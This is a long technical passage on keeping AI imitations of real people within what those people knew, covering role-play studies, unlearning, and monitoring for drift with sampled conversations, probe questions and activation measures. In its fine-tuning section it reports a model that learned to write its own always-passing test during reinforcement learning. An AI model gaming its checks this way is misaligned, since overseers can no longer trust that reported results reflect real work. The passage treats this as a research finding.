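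Models often break limits that they can state correctly. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. They asked, yes or no, whether the character knew of something outside the character's time or world. In a separate run, they asked a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" among the options. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit 86.9% of the time but declined to answer only 45.2%. In 519 cases it said that its character wouldn't know of some other figure but picked the correct fact about that figure anyway. In 510 of those cases it also answered correctly when playing that other figure, so few were lucky guesses.

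The correct response in this test was always "no" or a refusal, so a model that denied knowing anything would have got a perfect score. A supplier also needs questions that the person could answer. *Staying In Character* (2026) has both kinds. Across eight novels, it has 2,442 questions that a character could answer at a given point in the story and 1,944 that the character couldn't. It also restricts retrieval to what the character could know by that point.

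Restricting what the model reads works very well when the unwanted knowledge is in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied software that gives a model a record of the whole scene, including things its character can't hear or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. To allow for guessing, Zhang took the rate at which replies named the scene's own facts and subtracted the rate at which they named the twin's.

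By this measure, 11 open models scored 67 percentage points for using speech in a language their character didn't understand, and 72 points for using speech marked as inaudible. Most of them answered correctly when asked separately what the character had heard or understood. Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 9 points or below. They were mostly newer than the models in Han and colleagues' quiz, but the task was also different. The scene record stated the limit, while in the quiz the models had to infer what the character wouldn't know. If this difference in the task explains part of the gap, a prompt that lists particular subjects should work better than one that says only "you are a retired music teacher".

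Whether a model keeps to such a limit can also depend on details that look irrelevant. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, scored 0 points for inaudible speech in one prompt format and 62 after Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. A supplier who reorganises the double's prompt should therefore test the double again.

The most reliable remedy was to decide outside the model what the character could know. Software replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could observe, such as a friend putting something away. Across the 11 open models, leakage fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters used permitted information as often as before. Zhang also tried deleting the event entirely in four models. This stopped the leakage too, but characters mentioned what they could have seen in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the software kept the observable part.

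The supplier can likewise remove the lawyer's emails from the store and leave a note that a lawyer friend advised the teacher about the lease on the rehearsal hall. The double can then mention the dispute and the friend without repeating the legal advice.

Nobody can withhold the tax rule this way, because it is in the model's weights. The supplier could instruct the model to answer only from retrieved passages and otherwise to reply that it doesn't know, but the model may not follow that instruction either. If the model follows it strictly, the double will fail to answer questions that the teacher could, such as what the boiling point of water is, because the teacher never wrote the answers down.

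### Training it to say "I don't know"

The archive contains almost no examples of the teacher not knowing something, so the supplier can add some. It writes questions about subjects that the profile lists as "none" and asks her how she would reply. Shao, Li and colleagues called such examples "protective experiences" in *Character-LLM* (2023), an early project on training models to play particular characters.

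Suppose the supplier adds 300 refusals to the 73,000 messages. They make up only 0.4% of the examples, but they may be the only ones about tax, with no others to counteract them. The effect on other subjects is harder to predict, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured only how flattery and unsafe advice spread, and neither is much like saying "No idea, ask Martin". If refusals spread too little, the double will decline to discuss capital gains but still explain how to end a lease. If they spread too far, it will say it knows nothing about roses, even though the person may know about them.

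Grading can discourage an imitation from showing too much knowledge or too little. Under the scoring guide in *MOA* (2025), a paper on role-playing agents, an agent scores zero if it answers a question beyond its character's knowledge or refuses one within it. A subject counts as known if a reference answer addresses the question. To grade an imitation of the teacher this way, someone has to write the reference answers from her profile.

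Refusal training requires some of the teacher's time and one more training run. The system can still have the tax skill afterward, so a nephew who asks in an unusual way may still get the answer.

### Predicting her answer instead of playing her

Jiang and colleagues built HACHIMI-II, a system in which the model uses its knowledge to predict what a particular learner will do, instead of hiding that knowledge as role-play requires.

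In one example, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15, and the question asks for the average speed. The correct answer is 12, because the 600 metres take 50 minutes, but averaging the two speeds gives 12.5. The system had a third-grader's record on 30 earlier questions, with 80% correct overall and 43% on word problems. It wrote a description of this pupil and predicted that the pupil would average the speeds. Ordinary software rules then turned the prediction into limits on the answer, including one reasoning step and at most three sentences, and the model answered 12.5. The real pupil got the question wrong, while the three role-play methods all answered 12.

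Jiang and colleagues compared real and simulated groups of students by ranking each group from least to most accurate and averaging the gaps in accuracy between students of the same rank. If three real students scored 20%, 40% and 60% and all three simulated ones scored 80%, the gaps would be 60, 40 and 20 points, and the error would be 40 points. The table gives the results on three sets of exam data.

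| Data | Real students' average score | Plain role-play | HACHIMI-II | Error of the best role-play method | Error of HACHIMI-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade maths, in Chinese | 83% | 50% | 83% | 32.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Multiple-choice maths (Eedi) | 57% | 59% | 59% | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Brazilian science exam | 39% | 83% | 38% | 40.9 points | 16.9 points |

HACHIMI-II's error was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller than role-play's, but the 8.4 comes from the Chinese data, where role-play made the students too weak. Role-play greatly overestimated the average student only on the Brazilian exam, where HACHIMI-II's error was 2.4 times smaller but still about 17 points.

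The system is also much better at matching a student's general level than at predicting single answers. Its answers matched the real student's in being right or wrong on 75%, 61% and 63% of questions. A simulator that got every Chinese question right would have matched 83% of the time, and one that got every Brazilian question wrong would have matched 61% of the time. The results from tutoring conversations are more impressive. On two sets of transcripts, the system reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real learners' errors, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-play methods. An error counted as reproduced if an LLM judge classified it as having the same kind of knowledge, step and cause.

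The improvement seems to come mainly from predicting what the learner knows at each step. Without that prediction, the average score on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, even though the model still had a third-person description of each student. Zhang also found that changing the viewpoint alone achieves little. Open models that wrote a character's line as the scene's author leaked only about 6 points less than models that played the character.

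For the teacher's double, the model would first fill in a short form with what she knows about the nephew's question, whether she would attempt it and how sure she would sound. For the tax question, it would record that she can't do the sum and that she would send him to Martin. The model would then write the reply from the form, in her voice. This requires no training, but it could take three model calls per reply instead of one, and more when the software rejects an answer. It also needs evidence of what she gets right and wrong, which her messages mostly don't contain. Jiang and colleagues tested it on maths and science students with one underlying model, so it is not yet known whether it works for an imitation of a named adult.

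### A second model that decides what she would know

The supplier could also leave the decision to a separate model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing a pretrained model, not yet trained to act as an assistant, with an ordinary chat model. The pretrained model generates several replies, and the chat model selects one without rewriting it. On a scale where 1 means that generated and human text are indistinguishable, pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the pair scored almost the same. Chat models alone did substantially worse.

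That experiment measured how closely the replies resembled human conversation. To keep replies within what the person knows, Kang and colleagues propose a different supervisor, which would estimate the probability that someone with a given background knows a fact or method. If a reply used that knowledge, the supervisor would accept it with that probability and otherwise ask for another reply that avoided it. They say they are exploring this idea but report no results.

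There is some reason to expect a supervisor to work, because models recognise a character's limits more reliably than they stay within them, and the supervisor only has to recognise them. But most people have few limits as clear as a language they don't speak, and the small model that Wigbels and colleagues tested was poor at predicting which questions a particular person could answer. The supervisor, too, would need the teacher's profile.

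Accepting a fact with some probability also works better for imitating a crowd than for imitating one person. If the supervisor estimates that 5% of retired music teachers could do the tax sum, and accepts the answer with that probability each time, a nephew who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Since the real teacher either can do the sum or can't, the system should record its first decision and keep to it, or better, ask her. When the system rejects a reply, the second attempt relies on an instruction not to use the fact, which can fail like any other instruction.

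### Limiting how far fine-tuning spreads

Training only the later layers of a network can reduce how much some behaviours spread to other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers instead of the whole network lowered the slope β of the line that relates unsafe advice on the trained subject to unsafe advice on other subjects. The median reduction over ten pairs of subjects was 0.28. This method needs no extra resources, but it did not similarly reduce the spread of flattery.

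The effect of a 0.28 reduction in the slope depends on how often the model gives unsafe advice on the trained subject, so it is not the same as a 28-point drop in unsafe advice. If the slope falls from 0.80 to 0.52 and the intercept stays at −0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice in 98% of its answers on the trained subject has its predicted rate on another subject fall from 87% to 71%. For a model that does so in only 10% of its answers, the predicted rate rises from 6% to 12%. The measure is therefore useful mainly when the model has learned the trained behaviour well.

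Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a behaviour to its training prompt by adding a second penalty, which they call persona-preserving regularisation:

total penalty = L + D(original model, new model)

L is the usual penalty on the training examples. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the original's when both answer under the default prompt. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original gave two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the new model gives them 50% each, D is about 0.37.

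When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the extra penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% of answers, without reducing them under the training prompt. In reinforcement learning on programming problems without the penalty, the model learned to write its own test that always passed, and did so in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it did so in at most 0.2% of answers under any prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training. The more usual method, which penalises change under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating but reached only 40.7% accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over the usual method is uncertain.

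Neither experiment involved expert skills. Neither measure would remove the double's tax skill, because both keep a fine-tuned model closer to the underlying model in some respect, and the underlying model can do the sum. Persona-preserving regularisation protects the default assistant persona, which is probably where the double's answer comes from. These measures are worth considering if the supplier's tests show a change caused by fine-tuning, such as the extra chess puzzles the double solved afterwards.

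### Taking the knowledge out

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove selected knowledge from a finished model. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used it to make Mistral-7B, an open model, simulate a beginner at Python programming. They trained a LoRA to favour plausible wrong answers to questions about the 16 programming concepts they chose to remove, while trying to preserve the model's performance on other questions. The original model answered about 85% of test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% after unlearning with the smallest set of questions, and below 50% with the larger sets.

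When Song and colleagues retrained the weakened model on the correct answers, it recovered part of what it had lost. This is useful for a simulated pupil who is supposed to learn, but it also means that a supplier who updates a double with new material could bring back knowledge that was deliberately removed.

Training on wrong answers also causes a problem for the teacher's double. A simulated Python beginner should make plausible mistakes, but a double that confidently tells the nephew he owes tax on $230,000 has replaced real expertise the teacher lacks with false expertise. The supplier would also have to train the double to decline such questions, and check that weakening its tax arithmetic hadn't affected sums the teacher can do, such as splitting the cost of a hall among the choir. Unlearning also requires a model whose weights the supplier can change, and it has to be repeated for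 every subject she doesn't know, from leases to organic chemistry.

The most drastic measure is to train a model from scratch on restricted text. A model trained only on writing from before 1931 has no source for later discoveries and events, which could make it a good basis for imitating someone who died in 1930. But a cutoff date excludes only what nobody could have known at the time, so it can't reproduce the gaps in what the teacher happened to learn. The old text might include the US rule on inherited property, which dates from 1921, and would leave out nearly everything that has happened in her lifetime.

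The supplier could instead filter modern text by subject, but tax also comes up in novels, news reports and family advice columns, and the filter would have to find every mention in trillions of words. Training a capable model from scratch is far beyond a family's budget. It makes more sense for a research group that wants to imitate many people from the same period and can use one model for all of them.

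### Whether to limit the double at all

Some operators want the extra knowledge, as Harvard Business School does for its professors' doubles. A student trying to save a start-up may not care which professor knew what. Limiting a double's knowledge can also do harm. If the nephew writes that he has chest pain and a numb arm, a faithful imitation of a woman with no medical training might tell him to lie down. Even a family that wants a close likeness would presumably want the double to tell him to call an ambulance.

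The case for limits is strongest when people use the answer as evidence about the person. A researcher who asks simulated respondents about hotel resort fees wants to know what ordinary people understand, and better-informed answers distort the result. An employee who asks a chief executive's double about a contract may treat its reply as the company's position. The person imitated also has an interest in limits, since people may credit the teacher with tax advice she never gave, and blame her if it is wrong. For the nephew, limits are usually a minor inconvenience, because he can ask a general assistant the same question.

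An operator can largely meet both demands by letting the double answer and labelling whatever goes beyond the person's material. When the nephew asks about the house, the double could say in the teacher's voice that she always left tax to Martin. A separate box headed "General AI answer, not from your aunt" could then give the calculation in plain prose, without the joke about bars of rest. The change of voice matters because a familiar joke can make the advice feel like hers despite the label.

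The labels should come from the profile and from records of who wrote each passage. An answer about fingering could link to one of her recorded lessons, and one about the lease could carry a note that a friend had advised her. Roses are marked "unknown" in the profile, so the label there should be "We don't know whether she knew this". A link shows only that the system retrieved the passage, so somebody should still check a sample of answers to see whether the linked passages support them.

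Labelling may be easier than suppression because the system only has to recognise a limit. GPT-5.5 recognised its characters' limits 87% of the time. At that rate, 13 of every 100 off-profile answers would still reach the nephew under his aunt's name. Han and colleagues' quiz gives no rate for the opposite error, in which the system puts "not from your aunt" on something she really knew. If that happened too often, the family would learn to ignore the labels. The label also has to be in the text of the answer, because the nephew may copy the figure into an email to his sister and leave out a label shown in a separate box.

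## Monitoring the system in use

A double that passes every test on delivery can behave differently a month later. The AI company may replace the underlying model, the supplier may rewrite the prompt, or a great-niece may start law school and ask questions that nobody in the family asked before. Drift is a change in a deployed system's behavior over time, measured against a recorded baseline. An operator can detect it by reading a sample of real conversations, asking the system the same test questions on a schedule, or measuring the model's internal activity while it answers. Each method can miss some changes, and all of them depend on good records.

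### What to record

The supplier should be able to trace any answer to the exact system that produced it. For each answer it checks, it can keep a record like this one.

| Item | Entry for the nephew's question |
|---|---|
| Date and place in the conversation | 14 March 2026, ninth question |
| Underlying model and fine-tuned weights | exact version names |
| Prompt and settings | prompt 12, temperature 0.7 |
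| Retrieval store | version 5, with the passages it supplied |
| Subject and level in the profile | US tax on inherited property, "none" |
| Did the answer show skill? | yes |
| Did the answer claim expertise? | no |
| Judge | version name, and whether a person confirmed the verdict |

Skill and claimed expertise get separate marks, as in the tests before delivery, and skill can be marked "undecided". When the same undecided subject keeps coming up, the family knows to ask the teacher about it next.

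Model versions are hard to record because a provider can change a hosted model without telling anyone. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models change during long working sessions, therefore lists the exact name of every model tested and the dates of testing. Three of the models, all from Mistral, had names ending in "latest", which Mistral can switch to a new version at any time. When the researchers wanted to repeat a suspicious result with DeepSeek V3, their original provider no longer offered that model, so they had to get the same version from another provider. A supplier should use a model name that refers to one fixed version, if the provider offers one, and should log the date of every answer either way.

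### Sampled conversations

The most direct method is to take a random sample of conversations and count how many contain off-profile competence. If each conversation contains one question, the count depends on two things:

off-profile rate = share of questions that are off-profile × share of those answered with skill

Suppose the family's supplier also runs the double of a chief executive, and his staff use it enough for the supplier to sample 1,000 conversations a week. In a normal week, 5% of the questions concern subjects that his profile rules out, such as employment law. The double answers 40% of these with skill and deflects the rest, so the off-profile rate is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. Then the company announces a restructuring, and the share of off-profile questions rises to 10%. The double still answers 40% of them with skill, so the rate rises to 4% even though nobody has changed the model.

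A real change in the model could produce the same 4%, if the double started answering 80% of off-profile questions while those questions' share stayed at 5%. The supplier should therefore chart both shares as well as their product. But 5% of 1,000 conversations is only 50, which gives the 40% a margin of about ±14 points in any one week. If there are enough conversations, the supplier can use software to sort them by subject and then draw extra ones on off-profile subjects. With 400 of these, the margin shrinks to about ±5 points.

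The weekly count also varies by chance. At a true rate of 2%, the supplier should expect 20 cases in 1,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A common rule is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the average, which here means 34 cases or more. A system that hasn't changed will set off the alarm about once every eight years. Large changes set it off almost immediately, but small ones can go unnoticed for a while.

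| True off-profile rate | Expected cases a week | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 5% |
| 3% | 30 | 25% |
| 4% | 40 | 85% |
| 5% | 50 | 99% |

The restructuring would probably trigger the alarm in its first week, because it raises the leak rate to 4%. If the model's leak rate rose by half, to 3%, the alarm would go off in only about one week in four.

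A cumulative-sum chart catches small, lasting changes sooner because it remembers earlier weeks. The supplier picks a reference value halfway between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, in this case 25, halfway between 20 and 30. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = old total + this week's cases − 25

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes 10. In the following example it sounds in the fourth week, although no single week came near 34.

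| Week | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | 31 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 11 |

With these settings, a false alarm happens roughly once in ten years. At a true rate of 3%, the chart raises an alarm after about three weeks on average, compared with four for the weekly threshold. The gain is larger for smaller changes. At 2.5%, the chart takes about 11 weeks and the threshold about 21. A supplier can use both, since a sudden jump still shows up fastest in the weekly count.

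All these figures are valid only if the supplier knows the normal rate and the conversations are independent. A baseline from four weeks of data is still uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. If one employee has fifteen conversations with the double about the same contract dispute in a week, they can look like a change in the model. Sampling at most one conversation per user per week avoids this.

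The method works badly for the music teacher's double. If her family holds thirty conversations a week with it, a 2% rate means about one case every two weeks, which is too few to chart. Even with many conversations, a sample can only contain subjects that users raise. If nobody at the company asks the executive's double about medicine, the sample won't show that it would give a diagnosis.

### What judge errors do to the count

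Suppliers won't have people read 1,000 conversations a week, so an LLM judge will normally count the cases. A word search could catch an odd habit like mentioning goblins, but not a skill. Suppose a check against human markers shows that the judge detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Because real cases are rare, many of the conversations it flags may still be false positives.

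| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real off-profile competence | 20 | 18 |
| Everything else | 980 | about 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 38 |

The judge reports a rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 2%, and just over half of its flags are false. If the supplier knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

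Here the correction gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is the true rate. It fixes the average, but the false flags still add noise to the weekly count, so the alarm threshold has to rise from 34 cases to 56 flags. At that threshold, a true rate of 3% triggers the alarm only about one week in twelve.

The formula also depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate rises unnoticed from 2% to 3%, perhaps because the provider has updated the judge, the supplier will calculate an off-profile rate of 3.1% even though the double hasn't changed. Measuring the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-checked answers.

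Having a person read the 38 flagged conversations each week is usually cheaper. This removes the false flags and leaves about 18 of the 20 real cases. The supplier should also keep a few hundred answers that people have marked, and rerun the judge on them whenever the judge's version changes.

### Probe questions on a schedule

A probe question is a fixed test question whose expected answer follows from the profile. The supplier asks the same questions every time, so the result isn't affected by changes in what users ask, such as those caused by a restructuring or a great-niece at law school. For the teacher's double, a set might contain 40 questions on subjects that her profile marks "none", including several versions of the question about the inherited house, and 40 on subjects she knows well. The second group shows whether the double has started referring people to Martin for questions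 the teacher could answer herself, such as those about scales.

The supplier should run the probes after every change to the model, the prompt, the settings or the retrieval store. It should also run them on fixed dates, because a provider may update the model without announcing it. After a known change, the supplier can run the probes on the old and new versions together and compare the answers question by question, as in the original tests.

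Small sets of probes can mislead. Ding and colleagues' suspicious DeepSeek result came from five answers after a real working session and five after filler text. It suggested a shift of a full point in the unexpected direction, partly because the provider sometimes returned empty answers. With 125 answers of each kind, the shift was 0.44 points in the expected direction. Similarly, if the teacher's double declines all 40 off-profile probes, it could still answer as many as 7% of such questions, since a double that answers 7% has about a 5% chance of declining 40 in a row (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05).

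Probes also miss expertise in subjects they don't cover. A double that declines every tax question may still explain how to wire a fuse box. Replacing a few questions each quarter widens the coverage while leaving enough of the old ones to compare results over time.

The system must also not retain the probes used to test it. Some doubles save their conversations and retrieve passages from them later. If the supplier runs its probes on such a double, the double may later retrieve a question along with its answer. The supplier should run the probes on a copy, delete the copy afterwards, and keep the questions out of any future training data.

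### Drift within one conversation

Probes at the start of a conversation can miss a problem that appears later, as Xu and colleagues' simulated pupils showed. Ding and colleagues found a way to test the middle of a long conversation without disturbing it. They collected 57 working sessions with AI agents from 29 people, mostly on software projects. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied a session up to a chosen point, added one unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. If the answers differ, the session's content is responsible and not just its length.

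The 25 questions were mostly about the model itself, such as its favourite programming language. An LLM judge scored an answer 3 if it cautiously denied having preferences, as an assistant usually does, and 0 if it just picked Python and praised it. The main comparison used five of the questions at 12 points in one very long session. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler.

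The shift often came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted by 0.68 points after one step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had hardly shifted after five steps but had shifted by 0.68 points after 25, and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift within 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. A supplier who probes only after an hour of conversation may therefore detect drift but not learn that it began in the first few minutes.

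The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. When five judges scored the 57-session results for Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points, so the judges disagreed even about its direction. They agreed more about which models shifted most. In September 2026 tests of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 Astra by 0.01, so a supplier who changes the underlying model can't assume that the old drift results still apply.

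Ding and colleagues also asked simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France. The sessions did not change the scores of 21 of the 22 models tested, and the other model's small difference came from missing answers. This shows that the models had not simply become confused, but it is little evidence about expertise, because every model could answer these questions from the start and no profile specified that it shouldn't.

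In that study, the models moved away from the default assistant persona. A double can also drift towards that persona, which is the greater risk for off-profile competence. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions after each cut.

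The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but more when the user made practical requests. Scores fell for the character's style, staying in character, and fitting the character's background knowledge. The models grew more like the same models with no character, rather than becoming erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41% from the first round to the last. After 102 rounds of practical requests, Gemma 3 27B, still assigned to play Lestat, answered a question about crack cocaine with a plain explanation of what it is, how it works and its dangers.

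The nephew mostly asks the double practical questions. If he has spent half an hour on boilers and mortgages before asking about the tax, the double may by then have reverted to the default assistant persona and kept only a few of his aunt's jokes.

The study doesn't prove that this happens to doubles. Its "knowledge" score measured whether answers fitted the character's background, so it didn't count excess expertise separately. The characters came from prompts, and fine-tuning might hold an imitation in place for longer. The characters also faded less in larger models. Conversations of more than 100 rounds are longer than 99.99% of the real chats in one large collection. A human reviewer gave the same score as the judge to 64% of a sample of 50 character answers and came within one point on 94%, so the overall decline is more trustworthy than any single score.

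A supplier can use both designs. With the user's permission, it can copy a long conversation twice, cut one copy after the third question and the other near the end, and ask the tax question after each cut. It should do this with a conversation about the choir and one full of practical requests, then ask the same question after filler text. If the double answers the tax question only after the practical requests, the supplier has found drift that a sample of opening questions would miss.

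### Reading the model's internal activity

Besides using samples and probes to check what the system writes, operators can examine the numbers inside the model while it writes. At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in this space of numbers. An answer's position along such a direction shows how strongly the trait is present.

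Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind, in 2025. To find one for flattery, a researcher asks the model the same questions under two instructions, one to flatter the user and one not to, and averages the activations over each set of answers:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

This example uses three entries, though real vectors have thousands. If the activations average (2, 5, 1) for the flattering answers and (1, 2, 1) for the others, the vector is the difference, (1, 3, 0). To score a new answer, the researcher multiplies its activations by the vector entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the vector's length, √10. An answer at (1.5, 4, 2) scores 13.5/√10 ≈ 4.3. The flattering answers average 5.4 on this scale and the others 2.2, so the new answer lies about two-thirds of the way from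 the others' average to the flattering average.

A supplier could calculate such a score for every answer with very little extra computation and chart it in the same way as the off-profile rate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the scores tracked how strongly a system prompt called for a trait, but they did so only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, which is probably the closest of the tested traits to false expertise.

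Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the default assistant persona as a whole. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts per role. An LLM judge picked out the answers in which the model really played the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and then calculated

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

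They then measured how models moved along this axis during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. In coding and writing help, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, they drifted far from that range. This happened in all three models, with each of three different models simulating the user.

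The content of the user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next answer fell to the assistant end. Technical and practical how-to questions kept the models near that end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away. In one case, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information, and it took on the role. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations had moved back to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

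The warning sign in a double may be movement towards the assistant end of the axis, rather than away from it as in an ordinary chatbot. The nephew's tax question is the kind of message that causes this movement. A supplier could record where the teacher's double normally sits on the axis and watch for answers that land much closer to the assistant end. There might be little room to measure a shift, though, because roles such as tutor and consultant are already near that end, and an imitation of a piano teacher may start closer to it than an imitation of a poet would.

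It is also unclear how well the axis reflects what a user sees. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a long session, the activations moved as intended, but the answers scored slightly lower on assistant-like caution. Lu and colleagues had better results when they instead stopped activations from leaving the assistant's usual range. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% when users tried to trick the model by giving it a role. They suggest that the axis could serve as a live measure in deployed systems, but leave this to future work.

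Neither persona vectors nor the Assistant Axis has been shown to detect off-profile competence. Both measure the model's character, which may not match the skill it shows. A model may give the nephew the right tax figure while firmly in the teacher's character, or tell him to consult a tax adviser while in full assistant mode.

Some researchers have looked for expertise itself in activations for other purposes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studies bias about occupations. It builds an "expertise vector" from the difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences in which a beginner describes starting out. In a double, such a vector might detect claims of expertise, but it does not measure whether an answer is correct. *FOCUS* (2026) extracts separate vectors for experts in finance, law and medicine and uses them to improve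 a model in those subjects. A supplier could try the finance vector as a detector, but the study did not test it as one.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) comes closest. It uses simple classifiers to read a model's own level of expertise and its conversation partner's from the model's activations during a dialogue. The classifiers could read the partner's level in the early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The model's own level stayed readable throughout, but the researchers had specified that level in advance, so the classifier may have been detecting the instructions. The paper doesn't show that a classifier would detect a model going beyond its instructions.

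A supplier could test the idea by taking answers that people have already marked for skill, training a classifier on some subjects and trying it on others. The set would have to include wrong answers as well as correct ones and refusals. Otherwise the classifier might learn only to tell answers from refusals such as "Ask Martin", which a word search can do.

All of this requires access to the model's activations, which a supplier has if it runs an open model on its own computers but not if it only gets text back from a hosted model. This probably rules the method out for many commercial doubles. Lu and colleagues could use only open models, none of them at the frontier.

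### Whose messages the supplier reads

Sampling conversations means that a person or a model reads them, and they can contain private information. The nephew's question reveals that his godfather has died, what he inherited and what he sold it for. Employees may ask a chief executive's double about redundancy, pregnancy or a colleague's behaviour, and would be alarmed to learn that his office reads the transcripts. If a hosted model judges the conversations, the messages also go to another company.

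The supplier should tell users about the monitoring before they type anything, including who reads the samples and how long it keeps them. Ding and colleagues got written consent from each person whose sessions they used, and the consent stated which uses it allowed. They removed identifying details with software and had people check the remaining cases where necessary. A supplier can copy much of this, but removing names does little to hide who someone is in a small group. In a family of twelve, "a man asking about a house his godfather left him" identifies the nephew even without his name.

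The supplier can delete most messages once the judge has marked them and a person has read the flagged ones, because the charts need only the subject, the marks for skill and claimed expertise, and the version numbers. It then can't mark old conversations again when it changes the judge, which is another reason to keep a separate set of marked answers from people who agreed to this. When the customer is a company, the supplier can report counts by subject and leave out any subject that only a few employees raised. The chief executive can then learn that his double gives too much legal advice without learning who asked for it.

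Activation scores are less private than they look, because someone still has to read conversations to find out what the numbers mean. Probe questions involve no user messages unless the supplier places them inside real conversations, and the supplier can write invented conversations instead. Probe questions and an easy way to report a strange answer are probably enough for the teacher's family, since sampling would produce too few cases to chart anyway.

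## Tracing an alarm to its cause and responding

Suppose the off-profile rate of the chief executive's double has risen from 2% to 4% of conversations and crossed the alarm threshold. To find the cause, the supplier should first check whether users' questions or the judge's marking has changed, because either change can double the rate even if the system stays the same. It can then check the parts of the system one at a time.

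| Possible change | Comparison that settles it |
|---|---|
| Users ask different questions | Put last month's questions to the current system |
| The judge marks differently | Have one version of the judge mark both months' answers |
| The provider replaced the underlying model | Replay the same conversations on the old and new models |
| The retrieval store or memory gained other people's material | Replay the conversations with last month's store |
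| The supplier ran a new round of fine-tuning | Replay the conversations with the previous weights |

Each comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the prompt and the temperature. A double can give different answers to the same question, so the supplier should run every conversation several times on each version.

The mix of subjects in off-profile questions may change even if the overall share of off-profile questions stays the same. Suppose the double answers 60% of off-profile questions about employment law with skill, but only 20% of those about medicine. If staff ask about the two subjects equally often, it answers 40% of off-profile questions with skill. If a restructuring leads staff to ask four in five of those questions about employment law, the figure rises to 52%. The double still handles each subject as it did before, so it would still answer 40% of last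 month's off-profile questions with skill.

If the current judge also flags twice as many of last month's answers as were flagged at the time, the judge has changed and the imitation probably hasn't. If the old judge is no longer available, people can grade a random sample of each month's answers without knowing which month each answer came from.

A replaced model is easy to miss because the provider may keep the same name. For example, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a version that repeats itself less, under the same name (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*). If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the supplier can't replay anything on it, but can ask the new model the same probe questions and compare its answers with the old model's stored ones.

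If a double saves its conversations, users can add expertise to it without meaning to. A great-niece at law school may paste her lecture notes into a chat and ask the double to quiz her. A month later, the system may retrieve those notes to answer someone else's question about a lease. Investigators can check whether such additions matter by asking the same questions with an earlier copy of the saved conversations, and can find which passages matter by removing them in batches. If the double still shows the expertise without the notes, the model could supply it anyway.

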